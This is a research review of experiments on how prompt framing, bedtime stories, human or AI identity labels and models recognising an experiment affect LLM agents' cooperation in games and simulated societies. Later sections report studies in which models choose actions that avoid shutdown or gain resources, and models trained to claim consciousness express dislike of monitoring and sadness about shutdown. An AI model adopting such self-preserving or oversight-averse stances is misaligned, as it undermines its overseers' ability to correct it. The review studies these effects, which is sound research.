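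The friends' prompt, the strongest setting in the study, changed the goal as well as the story. The chief executive had to seek the largest profit for the firm, while the friend had to choose what was best for the friendship and for personal values, and was told that the other friend wanted the same. The numbers stayed fixed, but the points stood for something else.

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that the friends' setting raises cooperation by 31 percentage points over the business setting, even after a 30 per cent reduction for caution. But it reconstructs published rates for three models and the same four games instead of running new experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

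### A bedtime story before the game

In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) had agents running on Llama 3.1 70B play five rounds of the public goods game described above. Before the game, the researchers told some agents in the prompt that their behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story their mother had read to them every night. Eight of the stories were about cooperation and two were nonsense. Some of the other agents received no story, and the rest received an instruction to maximise their own reward.

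The researchers tested groups in which all four agents had the same text, groups with one player that never contributed, and groups in which each agent received a text at random. The table averages the results for each kind of text.

| Text | Share contributed, same text for all | Share contributed by the other three, with one free-rider | Tokens earned per agent, mixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 0.55 | 0.49 | 73.8 |
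| Maximise own reward | 0.48 | 0.50 | 90.9 |
| Nonsense stories | 0.69 | 0.60 | 69.5 |
| Cooperation stories | 0.86 | 0.61 | 66.1 |

The cooperation stories raised contributions by 31 percentage points compared with no story. But the nonsense stories raised them by 14 points, so almost half the effect didn't require a story about cooperation. The sentence about a mother's bedtime stories may have encouraged generosity by itself.

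*The Power of Stories* concludes that giving agents different stories reverses the benefit of sharing one and reduces collaboration. Agents with cooperation stories earned the least in mixed groups because they contributed more but received the same share of the pot. However, the payoffs don't show a fall in total cooperation. Agents would earn 50 tokens over five rounds if nobody contributed and 75 if everybody contributed everything. In mixed groups, the average across all twelve texts was 69.4, so agents contributed about 77 per cent of their tokens, compared with about 78 per cent in groups that shared a text. Mixing the texts mainly transferred earnings from generous agents to selfish ones.

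The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if everyone had a different story about cooperation, because the random texts included the selfish instruction and the controls.

A single free-rider did more damage, cutting the advantage of cooperation stories over no story from 31 percentage points to 12. The cooperation stories then worked no better than nonsense.

### Wording, year and participants

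Stories can also describe a player's whole life. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) generated long backstories by asking base models interview questions. They matched the resulting characters to participants in earlier human studies, then had the characters play two games. In the dictator game, a player divides $10 with somebody who has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, who receives triple the amount and may return some of it.

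In dictator games with human players, Americans gave $0.67 more to supporters of their own party than to supporters of the other in a 2014 study, and $2.40 more in a 2019 study. The 2019 researchers suspected that Americans had become more partisan, but the instructions and the source of participants had also changed. Moon and colleagues used the model Mistral-Small to simulate all eight combinations of instruction wording, year and participant source.

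| Change from the earlier study to the later one | Effect on the party gap, dictator game | Effect on the party gap, trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | +1.18 | +0.41 |
| Study year | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Participant pool | −0.02 | +0.27 |

Wording had the largest effect in both games. The 2014 dictator game instructions mentioned the recipient's party in a short line and said that earning more money meant being more successful. The 2019 version left out the remark about success and ended by asking how much to send to the "REPUBLICAN" or "DEMOCRAT", in capitals. Moon and colleagues suspect that this reminder made party more salient. They replaced the whole text, so the comparison doesn't show which sentence caused the effect.

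The simulation reproduced both human results well, with gaps of 0.72 and 2.38, but only when the prompt stated the year and a procedure kept each character's identity consistent. Without them, the gaps were 0.33 and 1.14. Matching two known results doesn't guarantee that people would behave as the simulated players did in the six untested combinations. The experiment is better evidence that instructions affect simulated players than that they caused the change among real Americans.

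The backstories sometimes helped avoid the caricatures that short personas produce. When the model Qwen-2.5 played Democrats in the 2014 dictator game, the partisan gap was 1.66 with a list of demographic answers and 0.72 with a backstory, close to the human figure of 0.66. But short profiles didn't always exaggerate partisanship, since they made the corresponding Republican gap too small.

### What newer models do

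Newer models often defect when the prompt contains no story. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B consistently defected in single-round play. The older GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated about half the time, though it contributed to the public good in about a fifth of cases.

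The prompts in *CoopEval* labelled the options A0 and A1 and told each model to maximise its own points. It therefore provides a baseline for games without a story, but doesn't test whether a different setting would increase cooperation.

In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models defected an average of 91 per cent of the time in 490 prisoner's dilemmas reduced to their payoffs. A separate test added explicit payoffs to realistic stories. Across 14 models, this moved choices in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games towards self-interest. The share of choices that fitted the self-interested solution rose by 7.7 percentage points, while the share that maximised joint welfare fell by 10.6 points.

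Other tests find that framing still matters. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 was sensitive to how the instructions framed a prisoner's dilemma, and repeats the test with three other recent models. The change in framing can be small. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), one pair of prompts has the same payoffs, ten rounds and goal of maximising points. The prompts differ mainly in how they describe the choices. One uses "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain.

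The effect varies by model. In *SODE* (2026), text emphasising the long term kept a reasoning model cooperating with generous opponents but hardly changed the behaviour of a model trained mainly to follow instructions. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), players repeatedly chose whether to take or to pass, the cooperative move, and the model mattered more than the type of prompt. In one version, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third decision onwards.

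Recent experiments don't all find defection. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that versions of Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at very high rates. Designers therefore can't assume that a newer model is more selfish, or that a story tested on one model will have the same effect on another.

### Values, expectations or familiar text

When a prompt gives an agent a new goal, the most natural explanation for a change in its behavior is a change in values. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 why it cooperated with a friend, it answered that the friendship mattered more than a few points. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of why it made a choice, but here it fits the prompt, which put the friendship first.

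The dictator game helps to separate values from expectations because the recipient makes no decision. The wording of the instructions still had a large effect on the party gap, which expectations about the recipient's next move can't explain. The wording may have changed how much the simulated player cared about party, or it may just have made a partisan answer a more likely continuation of the text.

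Expectations matter more in games such as the stag hunt. With Lorè and Heydari's payoffs for that game, a player who wants only points should cooperate if the chance that the other will cooperate is above one in six. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, such a player should defect even if the other is certain to cooperate. A story can therefore change cooperation in that game by changing expectations only if the players also want to return cooperation or believe that they will both choose alike.

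In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling models how similar the other player was could induce them to cooperate. A lower similarity score was enough when cooperation brought larger benefits. The models may have cooperated because they expected the other player to choose as they did. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 also changed its play when it received information about its opponent or had to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

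Models don't always use what they could infer about others. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a coordination game in which people usually take turns getting their preferred outcome, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every round. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people's cooperation rate fell from 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner to 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Several models cooperated at nearly the same rate in both conditions, and two cooperated more when partners changed.

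When a change to the prompt affects cooperation but should affect neither the agents' values nor their expectations, familiar text is the best explanation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number and found large changes in cooperation. When no payoff exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one, which is hard to explain as the persona changing the agent's values. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found no qualitative change when it multiplied payoffs by 3 or 10, so the effect depends on the experiment.

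The bedtime story experiment supports the same conclusion. When Großmann and colleagues increased the group from 4 to 32 agents, the return on each token an agent contributed fell from 0.375 to 0.047, but agents without a story still contributed about 54 per cent. The researchers also note that their cooperation stories were full of words about teamwork and may have resembled passages in the training data.

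Familiarity with a game can also encourage defection. A bare payoff table resembles an exercise from a game theory textbook, where defection is the correct answer. One Gemini response in *CoopEval* identifies the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma before defecting.

GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 both responded to changes in incentives, so familiar text doesn't fully explain their behavior. In the journal version of their study, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (2024), Lorè and Heydari suggest that the models' behavior comes from a mixture of reasoning about the setting, leftovers from training data and mistakes in logic or arithmetic. Mistakes certainly affected GPT-3.5, which at one point treated 2 points as more than 3.

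### From short games to towns

The defection in *CoopEval* poorly predicts behaviour in a simulated town, because villagers rarely see a payoff table or an order to maximise their own points, and they meet again. In the same study, repeating the game with the same partners was enough to raise the models' average score from 7 in single-round games to 59, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 100 the payoff from full cooperation. With changing partners and a record of past behaviour, the models scored only 23 to 32.

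The stories may also have a larger or smaller effect in a town. Großmann's agents read their story once and played five rounds, whereas a scaffold can repeat the lore at every step, as Project Sid's did with the village goals. Repetition could strengthen the effect. But agents in a town also remember who helped and who didn't, which could weaken it, since one free-rider was enough to remove most of the stories' advantage within five rounds.

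Connections between villagers may not restore cooperation. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* found that its agents behaved much the same with or without a fixed network. They responded less than people do to others' actions, and often alternated between two behaviours regardless of their neighbours. Agents with richer memories might do better, but that needs testing in the town.

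The direction of a story's effect is more likely to carry over than its size. In Harrow End, the oath to bring in the harvest together would probably make villagers more willing to help on the first day. Whether they keep helping may depend more on how many of their neighbours turn up.

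## Telling agents that they are humans or AIs

How Agnes treats her neighbours may also depend on whether her prompt describes them as humans or AIs. A designer can turn the villagers of Harrow End into AIs with one sentence, but that sentence usually contains several claims. For example, Roytburg and Ippolito put a line about "a social platform for AI agents and their humans" in every prompt. It describes the agent, the other members and the kind of community they belong to.

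### Four statements

| Statement | Example for Agnes | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| You are an AI | You are an AI agent that runs the bakery. | The character the model plays |
| The others are AIs | Piet and the other villagers are AI agents. | How far she trusts them and what she expects of them |
| The others are copies of you | Piet and the others run on the same model as you. | Whether she expects them to choose as she does |
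| This is a society of AIs | AIs founded Harrow End and govern it. | Which norms and stories seem to fit the place |

Any of these statements can be true without the rest. Agnes could be the only AI in a human village, or live among AIs from five different companies. All the agents in Smallville ran on the same model, but their prompts described people. A single word can also combine two of the statements, as when a prompt mentions "another AI agent" and so implies that the agent reading it is an AI too.

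### Playing against your own name

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested how models behave when told they are playing against themselves. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each received 10 points per round, and contributions to the common pot were multiplied by 1.6. After every round, the models saw the total contribution and their own earnings.

In one condition, the prompt began, "You will play a game with one other AI agent." In the second, it told each model by name that it would play with itself, so GPT-4o was told that it would play with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3 235B. The researchers also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of instructions in each condition.

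In the first experiment, the prompts repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round and asked for the model's reasoning before its contribution. The second experiment used reworded prompts without the reminders or the request for reasoning. The table shows how many more points a model gave per round when the prompt used its own name, averaged over the partner's three possible instructions.

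| Model | Experiment | Told to favour the group | Rules only | Told to favour itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First | −2.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | First | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | First | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | First | −2.8 | −0.3 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | Second | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Second | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Second | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
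| Qwen3 235B | Second | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave less when told to serve the group and more when told to serve themselves. Sonnet showed mainly the increase. Llama, the apparent exception, was probably reacting to what Qwen3 gave rather than to the name. Its contributions moved in the same direction as Qwen3's in all nine combinations, and it was the only model without a gap of 2 to 3 points in the opening round, when no model had yet seen the pot.

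The second experiment produced much smaller differences, and the generosity of selfish players disappeared. Long and Teplica suspect that the constant reminders made the models more cautious, but they also changed the wording and stopped asking the models for their reasoning. In each experiment, only five or six of the nine combinations gave statistically significant results.

The prompt named the opponent but contained no sentence such as "this is you", so it worked as intended only if the model recognised its own name. Sonnet sometimes complained about the reminders, and it didn't always recognise that the opponent was itself. In one round, it took "Claude Sonnet 4" as a hint that it was facing an AI and not a human.

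In a third experiment, the statement was true. Four copies of one model, all given the same instruction, played 50 games together in each condition.

| Model | Told to favour the group | Rules only | Told to favour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | More, by up to 2.5 points | More in the first half | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | More, by up to 1.5 points | No clear difference | Less, after about five rounds |
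| GPT-4o | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Qwen3 235B | More in the first five rounds | No clear difference | More, by up to 2.5 points |

Under the group instruction, Sonnet gave less in response to its own name when it had one partner, but more when it had three. This reversal has at least two possible causes. Real copies can amplify an effect, because when a sentence makes each copy slightly more generous, each copy also sees a larger pot. The groups were also larger.

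No model in these experiments was told that it or its counterpart was human. The results compare copies with other AIs, so they don't show whether labeling an agent human rather than AI makes a difference.

### Copies and like-minded strangers

When a model sees its own name given as the other player's, it learns who that player is and can also guess how that player will choose. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) separated these two effects in an experiment covering over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The researchers conclude that apparent self-recognition is an inference about how the other player will decide.

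The payoffs in *The AI in the Mirror* show why such an inference could matter. With two players, a player who puts an extra point into the pot gets 0.8 back, a loss of 0.2. If the partner matches that point with probability b, the expected return is 0.8 + 0.8b, so a purely selfish player should contribute when it thinks b is above one quarter. Players who expect a copy to match them would behave like the selfish models in Long and Teplica's first experiment.

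The same reasoning can't explain why models gave less when they were supposed to favour the group, because every point they gave became 1.6 points for the group whatever the partner did. Long and Teplica suggest that these models were wary of being exploited. Correlation may also work differently in different models, since Za and colleagues found that model families responded in opposite directions to the same instruction about rationality.

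*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* further supports the inference. Nine models were told how closely they resembled the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. In a prisoner's dilemma, six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80, but its cooperation fell to zero above that. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely joint welfare.

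However, Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that measured only noise, and three models cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. Evidently, just mentioning similarity can be enough to increase cooperation. If the lore of Harrow End said that all its villagers "share one mind", they might cooperate more even if they ran on five different models.

### Human and AI neighbours

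The label "AI" can also affect whose answers a model accepts. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with replies from seven supposed participants who all chose the same wrong one. In one of three comparisons, the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant in a study with both AIs and humans, and labelled all seven participants as one or the other. The other two comparisons used model families, or two groups with arbitrary colours, instead. The table shows how often models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one. Without labels, they did so 13.3 per cent of the time.

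| Division | The seven belong to the model's group | The seven belong to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Models followed participants labelled as AIs more often than unlabelled ones, while the human label made no significant difference. But sharing the label "Group Blue" had nearly as large an effect as sharing the label "AI", so most of the increase may come from sharing any label. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent and most of the group effects disappeared.

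Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, used 64 agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, where a gain for one meant a loss for the other. When both groups were agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared and choices returned to the middle of the range. The researchers attribute this to a norm of consideration for humans that models learn in training. This fits Soffer's result that models discounted the opinions of outsiders unless they were human.

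Both experiments changed what the others were and kept the agent's own identity fixed. No one appears to have run a whole agent society twice, describing every agent as a human in one run and as an AI in the other, while holding everything else constant. In the closest experiments with whole societies or long-lived agents, Alisch and colleagues replaced one collection of personas with another, and Cloos and colleagues removed a description of the agent's character. Claims that telling agents that they are AIs makes a society strange therefore have not been tested directly.

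Evidence about the effect of telling a model "you are a human" is also thin. Ma found in *Can Machines Think Like Humans* that giving models a human-like identity did not make them play dictator games as people do, and that the differences between models followed no clear pattern.

Part of the difficulty is that a new identity rarely fits the old biography. Agnes, for example, has a father who retired and has baked bread for years. A prompt that calls her an AI but keeps the father contradicts itself, but if the designer deletes him, the persona changes along with the frame.

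### The science-fiction hypothesis

A model prompted with a village setting can draw on descriptions of thousands of real villages. Until recently, there were no real societies of AIs to describe, so writing about them was largely fiction and speculation in which machines become conscious, invent secret languages and revolt against their makers. According to the science-fiction hypothesis, including the words "this is a society of AIs" in a prompt makes such plots more likely, even if the designer wanted a quiet village and the agents have no grievance.

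The hypothesis applies more strongly to a society of agents than to a single agent. Post-training trains models to associate "you are an AI" with the helpful Assistant, but it teaches them much less about how a hundred Assistants should live together. That leaves more room for stories to influence how they behave as a group. This may change as training data starts to include reports about real agent platforms.

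Fiction makes up a good part of models' training data. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an analysis of about 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA, of which about a third were fiction. That third covers fiction of all kinds, including romance and detective novels, so it is weak evidence of how often AIs appear in the training data.

That fiction is also less uniform than the hypothesis suggests. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) had a language model tag the causes of bad decisions by AIs and robots in 783 works. The most common cause was a misinterpreted directive, at 14.8 per cent, just ahead of utilitarian calculation, at 14.6. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1 per cent and self-determination for only 0.2. A model that imitated these stories would more often misinterpret an order than rebel. But the tags describe decisions by individual machines, and stories about whole societies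 of AIs may be different.

Wording can also directly evoke stock characters. The forum post *What am I if not an AI* asked a version of Llama what sort of artificial being it was, if not an AI. In every run, it described itself as a cyborg and gave a backstory that explained the implant. When asked what it was if it was artificial, it tended to say it was an android.

### Experiments on training text about AIs

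To test whether such text changes behaviour, researchers have to change what a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including evil fictional machines such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AIs in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's. They included research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and plot summaries.

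The researchers then addressed each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action typically helped the AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts and resembled situations described in the synthetic documents. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Text about AIs in training | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
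|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is the best direct evidence for the hypothesis, since removing ordinary discussion of AI made the models' AI character behave better. But the models still made the bad choice in 22 to 31 per cent of scenarios after filtering, which means much of the behaviour had other sources. Adding stories about bad AIs had only a small effect, and none on scenarios the stories didn't cover. Adding stories about good AIs had a far larger effect, which suggests that a designer who fears a robot revolt might do more by adding examples of peaceful AIs than by removing frightening ones.

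Further training weakened the effects without removing them. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text made bad choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. They filtered research and news along with fiction, and their synthetic documents mixed all of these, so the results apply to text about AIs in general. The tests used isolated multiple-choice questions, which are very different from agents talking to each other for days.

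Other experiments train finished models on new text. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes one by Chua and colleagues, who trained models on claims of being conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, none of which appeared in the training text. They behaved as if a conscious AI would have a standard set of wishes. This is consistent with having learned the character from stories, but they could also have learned it from philosophy or forum debates, and the experiment doesn't trace the wishes to fiction. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models, and all three remained cooperative in practical tasks.

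Stories about humans can change the AI character too. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories in which one person helps another. In one set, the helper starts talking about bees when told not to do something, a habit a model would be unlikely to pick up by accident. The AI assistant then showed traits of this kind in ordinary conversations, and it became harmful after insults if the helpers in its stories did. Apparently a character doesn't have to be a machine to influence the Assistant, provided the two have similar roles.

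Some agent behavior that looks like science fiction may instead come from the scaffold, the software that runs the agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) suggests that the contemplative tone of agents on Moltbook comes more from instructions to reflect in their scaffold, OpenClaw, than from human philosophical writing, which tends to be argumentative online. Changing whether agents are told they are humans or AIs would not remove this influence if the instructions stayed in place.

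### A frame that happens to be true

The agents are AIs, so they are playing a part under the human frame, although the science-fiction hypothesis treats the AI frame as the one that distorts behaviour. An agent that mentions losing its memory between sessions, or wonders whether a copy of it is running elsewhere, may be describing its scaffold. If Agnes, under an AI frame, says she can't recall yesterday's customers, she may be reporting a failed retrieval. A researcher who counts every mention of memory or copies as a science-fiction theme would misclassify her remark. Claims about a secret language that appears nowhere in the logs are better evidence that an agent is borrowing a plot from science fiction.

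Removing the identity sentence doesn't provide a neutral comparison. AI companies train chat models to present themselves as AIs, so a model given no identity still plays the Assistant. It also has to guess whether the other participants are humans or AIs. Soffer and colleagues note that their models may have taken unlabelled participants for humans, which could explain why adding the human label changed so little.

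A designer can replace a model's trained identity with a new one, but how well the new one holds may depend on the model. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's model of itself causes its behaviour. A follow-up post, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, reports that models given a contradictory identity in the system prompt often preferred to keep it when offered a coherent one. The pattern was weaker in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are more likely to notice the contradictions. If the same applies to human identities, two models told that they are humans in a simulated village might behave differently only because one finds that identity harder to believe.

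Base models avoid part of the problem because they have no trained Assistant persona for an assigned identity to override. Moon and colleagues found that base models given long backstories reproduced people's identity-based behaviour more faithfully than chat models given a persona, which is the usual approach. But leaving the identity out of a base model's prompt does not create a neutral condition, because the model infers a speaker from the remaining text. If that text mentions flour, an oven and a harvest, the speaker will most likely be a human baker.

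## When agents recognise the experiment

A model can infer from its prompt which experiment is being run, as well as who is speaking. Suppose Agnes reads that ten neighbours have all given the same wrong answer before she has to give hers. The model may recognise a famous conformity experiment and continue the text the way accounts of that experiment usually end. The village would then seem to conform because the model was reproducing a known result. Psychologists had a similar problem with human volunteers decades before language models existed.

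### Orne's good subjects

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, described how far people will go to help an experimenter. Acquaintances who agreed to do a favour and were then asked to do five push-ups typically asked "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, volunteers received 2,000 sheets of numbers, each requiring 224 additions. One experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteer did. These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

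Orne argued that volunteers want the study to succeed, so they look for its purpose and, often without realising it, behave in a way that supports the hypothesis. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis the experiment's demand characteristics. These cues include campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the treatment should change the result.

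In one of Orne's studies, only subjects who could state the hypothesis showed the predicted effect. He obtained stronger evidence by changing the cues subjects received. At the time, researchers were reporting that people who saw and heard almost nothing for hours became disturbed. Orne and a colleague left people alone for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The other had no button and was told they were only controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, although only six differences passed a lenient significance threshold. Neither group was deprived of sight or sound, so the cues must have produced the difference.

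The effect can also reverse when the purpose is too obvious, because, as Orne noticed, people may then try especially hard to be honest. So even if we know that subjects have guessed the hypothesis, we can't tell from that alone which way the guess will push their behaviour.

### How a model differs from a volunteer

A language model has probably been trained on a study's original paper, several textbook summaries and the replications, whereas a student participant may have heard rumours about it. Training to follow instructions and produce likely text can make the model behave like a good subject, even if it doesn't care about science. The prompt may even make it explicit that the agents are in a simulation. In one simulation of fake news, the agents' prompt included the statement that they were "simulating a real person in this role-play".

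Language models make it easier to test whether subjects can guess an experiment's purpose. Asking volunteers beforehand spoils them as subjects, and asking them afterwards lets their own behaviour influence the answer. Orne instead explained the procedure to other people who never went through it and asked them what it was for. With a language model, researchers can ask a fresh copy without disturbing the agents in the simulation.

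### The PIMMUR principles

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of question to audit published simulations. They first reviewed about 40 papers and derived six requirements for simulations that claim to reproduce human social behaviour.

| Principle | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, preferences or ways of thinking | The agents differ only in name |
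| Interaction | Agents influence each other through messages or shared surroundings | The prompt states that ten others chose A, but there are no others |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a record of what has happened | Each agent acts once and forgets |
| Minimal control | Prompts contain only what agents need to perceive, act and communicate | The prompt tells agents to show a particular bias |
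| Unawareness | Agents don't know the hypothesis, the design or how researchers will judge the result | The prompt lays out a famous experiment |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from real human societies | The only benchmark is a mathematical model |

A prompt can satisfy minimal control without satisfying unawareness, because the first depends on what the researchers write and the second on what the model works out. For example, a bare description of the prisoner's dilemma gives no advice on how to play, but almost any current model will recognise the game.

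Under Zhou and colleagues' rule, an instruction breaches minimal control if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect would plausibly disappear. This is the reasoning behind an ablation, applied by reading the prompt instead of rerunning the simulation. Whether an instruction is a breach also depends on what the study claims. Norman's persona in Project Sid, which instructs him to convert others, would be a breach in a study claiming that agents spontaneously become missionaries, but not in a study of how a planted religion spreads. The principles don't apply to studies of how a group of machines behaves in its own right, rather than as a model of human society.

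### How often models identified the study

For the September 2026 version, Zhou and colleagues searched four databases and found 350 eligible papers containing 576 simulations. They gave the original instructions to six models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, then told each model to forget the instructions, infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon under study. An answer counted as recognition only if it named the phenomenon and correctly described how it works. Three language models judged the answers.

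On average, the models recognised 65.2 per cent of the simulations. In the 2025 version, which tested the instructions from 32 papers, GPT-4o and Qwen-3 each recognised 53.1 per cent. The two samples differ, so the rise doesn't show that newer models are better at recognising experiments.

To measure steering, the researchers gave the same six models each study's instructions and goal, and asked whether the wording pushed agents towards the desired result. On average, 50.6 per cent of the answers were yes.

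| Kind of simulation | Recognised | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity and peer influence | 83.9% | 39.6% |
| Spread of information and misinformation | 73.1% | 59.6% |
| Emergence of norms, institutions and culture | 62.5% | 49.2% |
| Collaboration and division of labour | 47.2% | 68.5% |
| Open-ended agent societies | 25.0% | 56.2% |
| All 576 simulations | 65.2% | 50.6% |

The steering figures depend heavily on which model does the auditing. Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27 per cent of the simulations and GPT-5.6 flagged 72 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, agreement between the models and human reviewers averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged ordinary personality traits, which the reviewers accepted as a source of variety. However, many papers published only part of their prompts, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the missing parts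 would have shown more steering.

The low recognition rate for open-ended societies, the category that includes Smallville, is weak evidence that models fail to recognise these simulations. There were only ten of them, and a simulated town has no single phenomenon to name, so a model could be quite certain that its prompt came from a simulation and still fail the test. The question also told models that they were being studied, since it referred to the phenomenon "that the user is studying on you". The results therefore show what models can work out once they know that there is a study, which may be more than they would notice by themselves.

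The Smallville paper was also one of only four in the first review that met all six principles. That verdict was generous, because the study's designers had planted the idea of the party.

### Five experiments rerun

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published experiments, first as designed and then under their principles.

| Reported effect | Main change in the rerun | Original design | Rerun |
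|---|---|---|---|
| Agents come to believe fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believe it | 32.8% believe it |
| Relationships among three agents become balanced | Agents infer who likes whom from conversation | 60.7% balanced | 34.4% balanced |
| A message stays accurate along a chain of 15 agents | No instruction to be accurate | Meaning fades slowly | Meaning fades faster |
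| Agents switch to their peers' answer | Agents talk to their peers instead of reading a list of answers | Odds of switching about 1.5 times as high | Lower |
| A few agents collect many of the connections | Agents meet and form impressions instead of reading friend counts | Pattern present | Pattern present |

Four effects weakened and one persisted. Some versions of the fake news effect disappeared. When the false story concerned basic science, such as hurricanes at the equator, all the agents rejected it within five rounds in nearly every rerun.

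Not all the weaker results show that agents had been acting on their knowledge of the experiment. In the balance experiment, a group of three counts as balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two friends share an enemy. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that people prefer such relationships. The original prompts told each agent who liked whom, then asked whether it would view another agent positively or negatively. In the rerun, agents had to guess the relationships from group conversations. They gave their opinions in their own words, which a program then classified as positive or negative.

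The rerun made Heider's theory harder to recognise, but it also withheld information from the agents and changed the measurement. When the researchers introduced the changes in stages, adding conversation alone made almost no difference. The version with the unawareness change was 26 percentage points below the original, but that change also hid the relationships, and an agent can't side with a friend against a common enemy if it doesn't know who the enemy is. The 2025 version of the paper reported a balanced rate of only 10.9 per cent for the rerun, so the size of the fall clearly depends on details of the procedure.

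The rerun of the peer influence experiment has a similar problem. A list of identical answers may exert more pressure than a short conversation, whether or not the model recognises a classic study.

### One steering sentence and its removal

The fake news experiment is easier to interpret because the researchers removed or reversed one instruction and kept the rest of the prompt the same. All three versions used 30 agents that talked to each other for 20 rounds.

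| Version | What the agents read | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | "As humans often exhibit confirmation bias, you should demonstrate a similar tendency", with an explanation of the bias | Whether agents follow an instruction to be biased, and how news spreads if they do |
| Neutral | The same prompt without that passage | Whether agents favour news that suits their beliefs when nobody asks them to |
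| Reversed | An instruction to favour news that contradicts their beliefs | How far an instruction can push them the other way |

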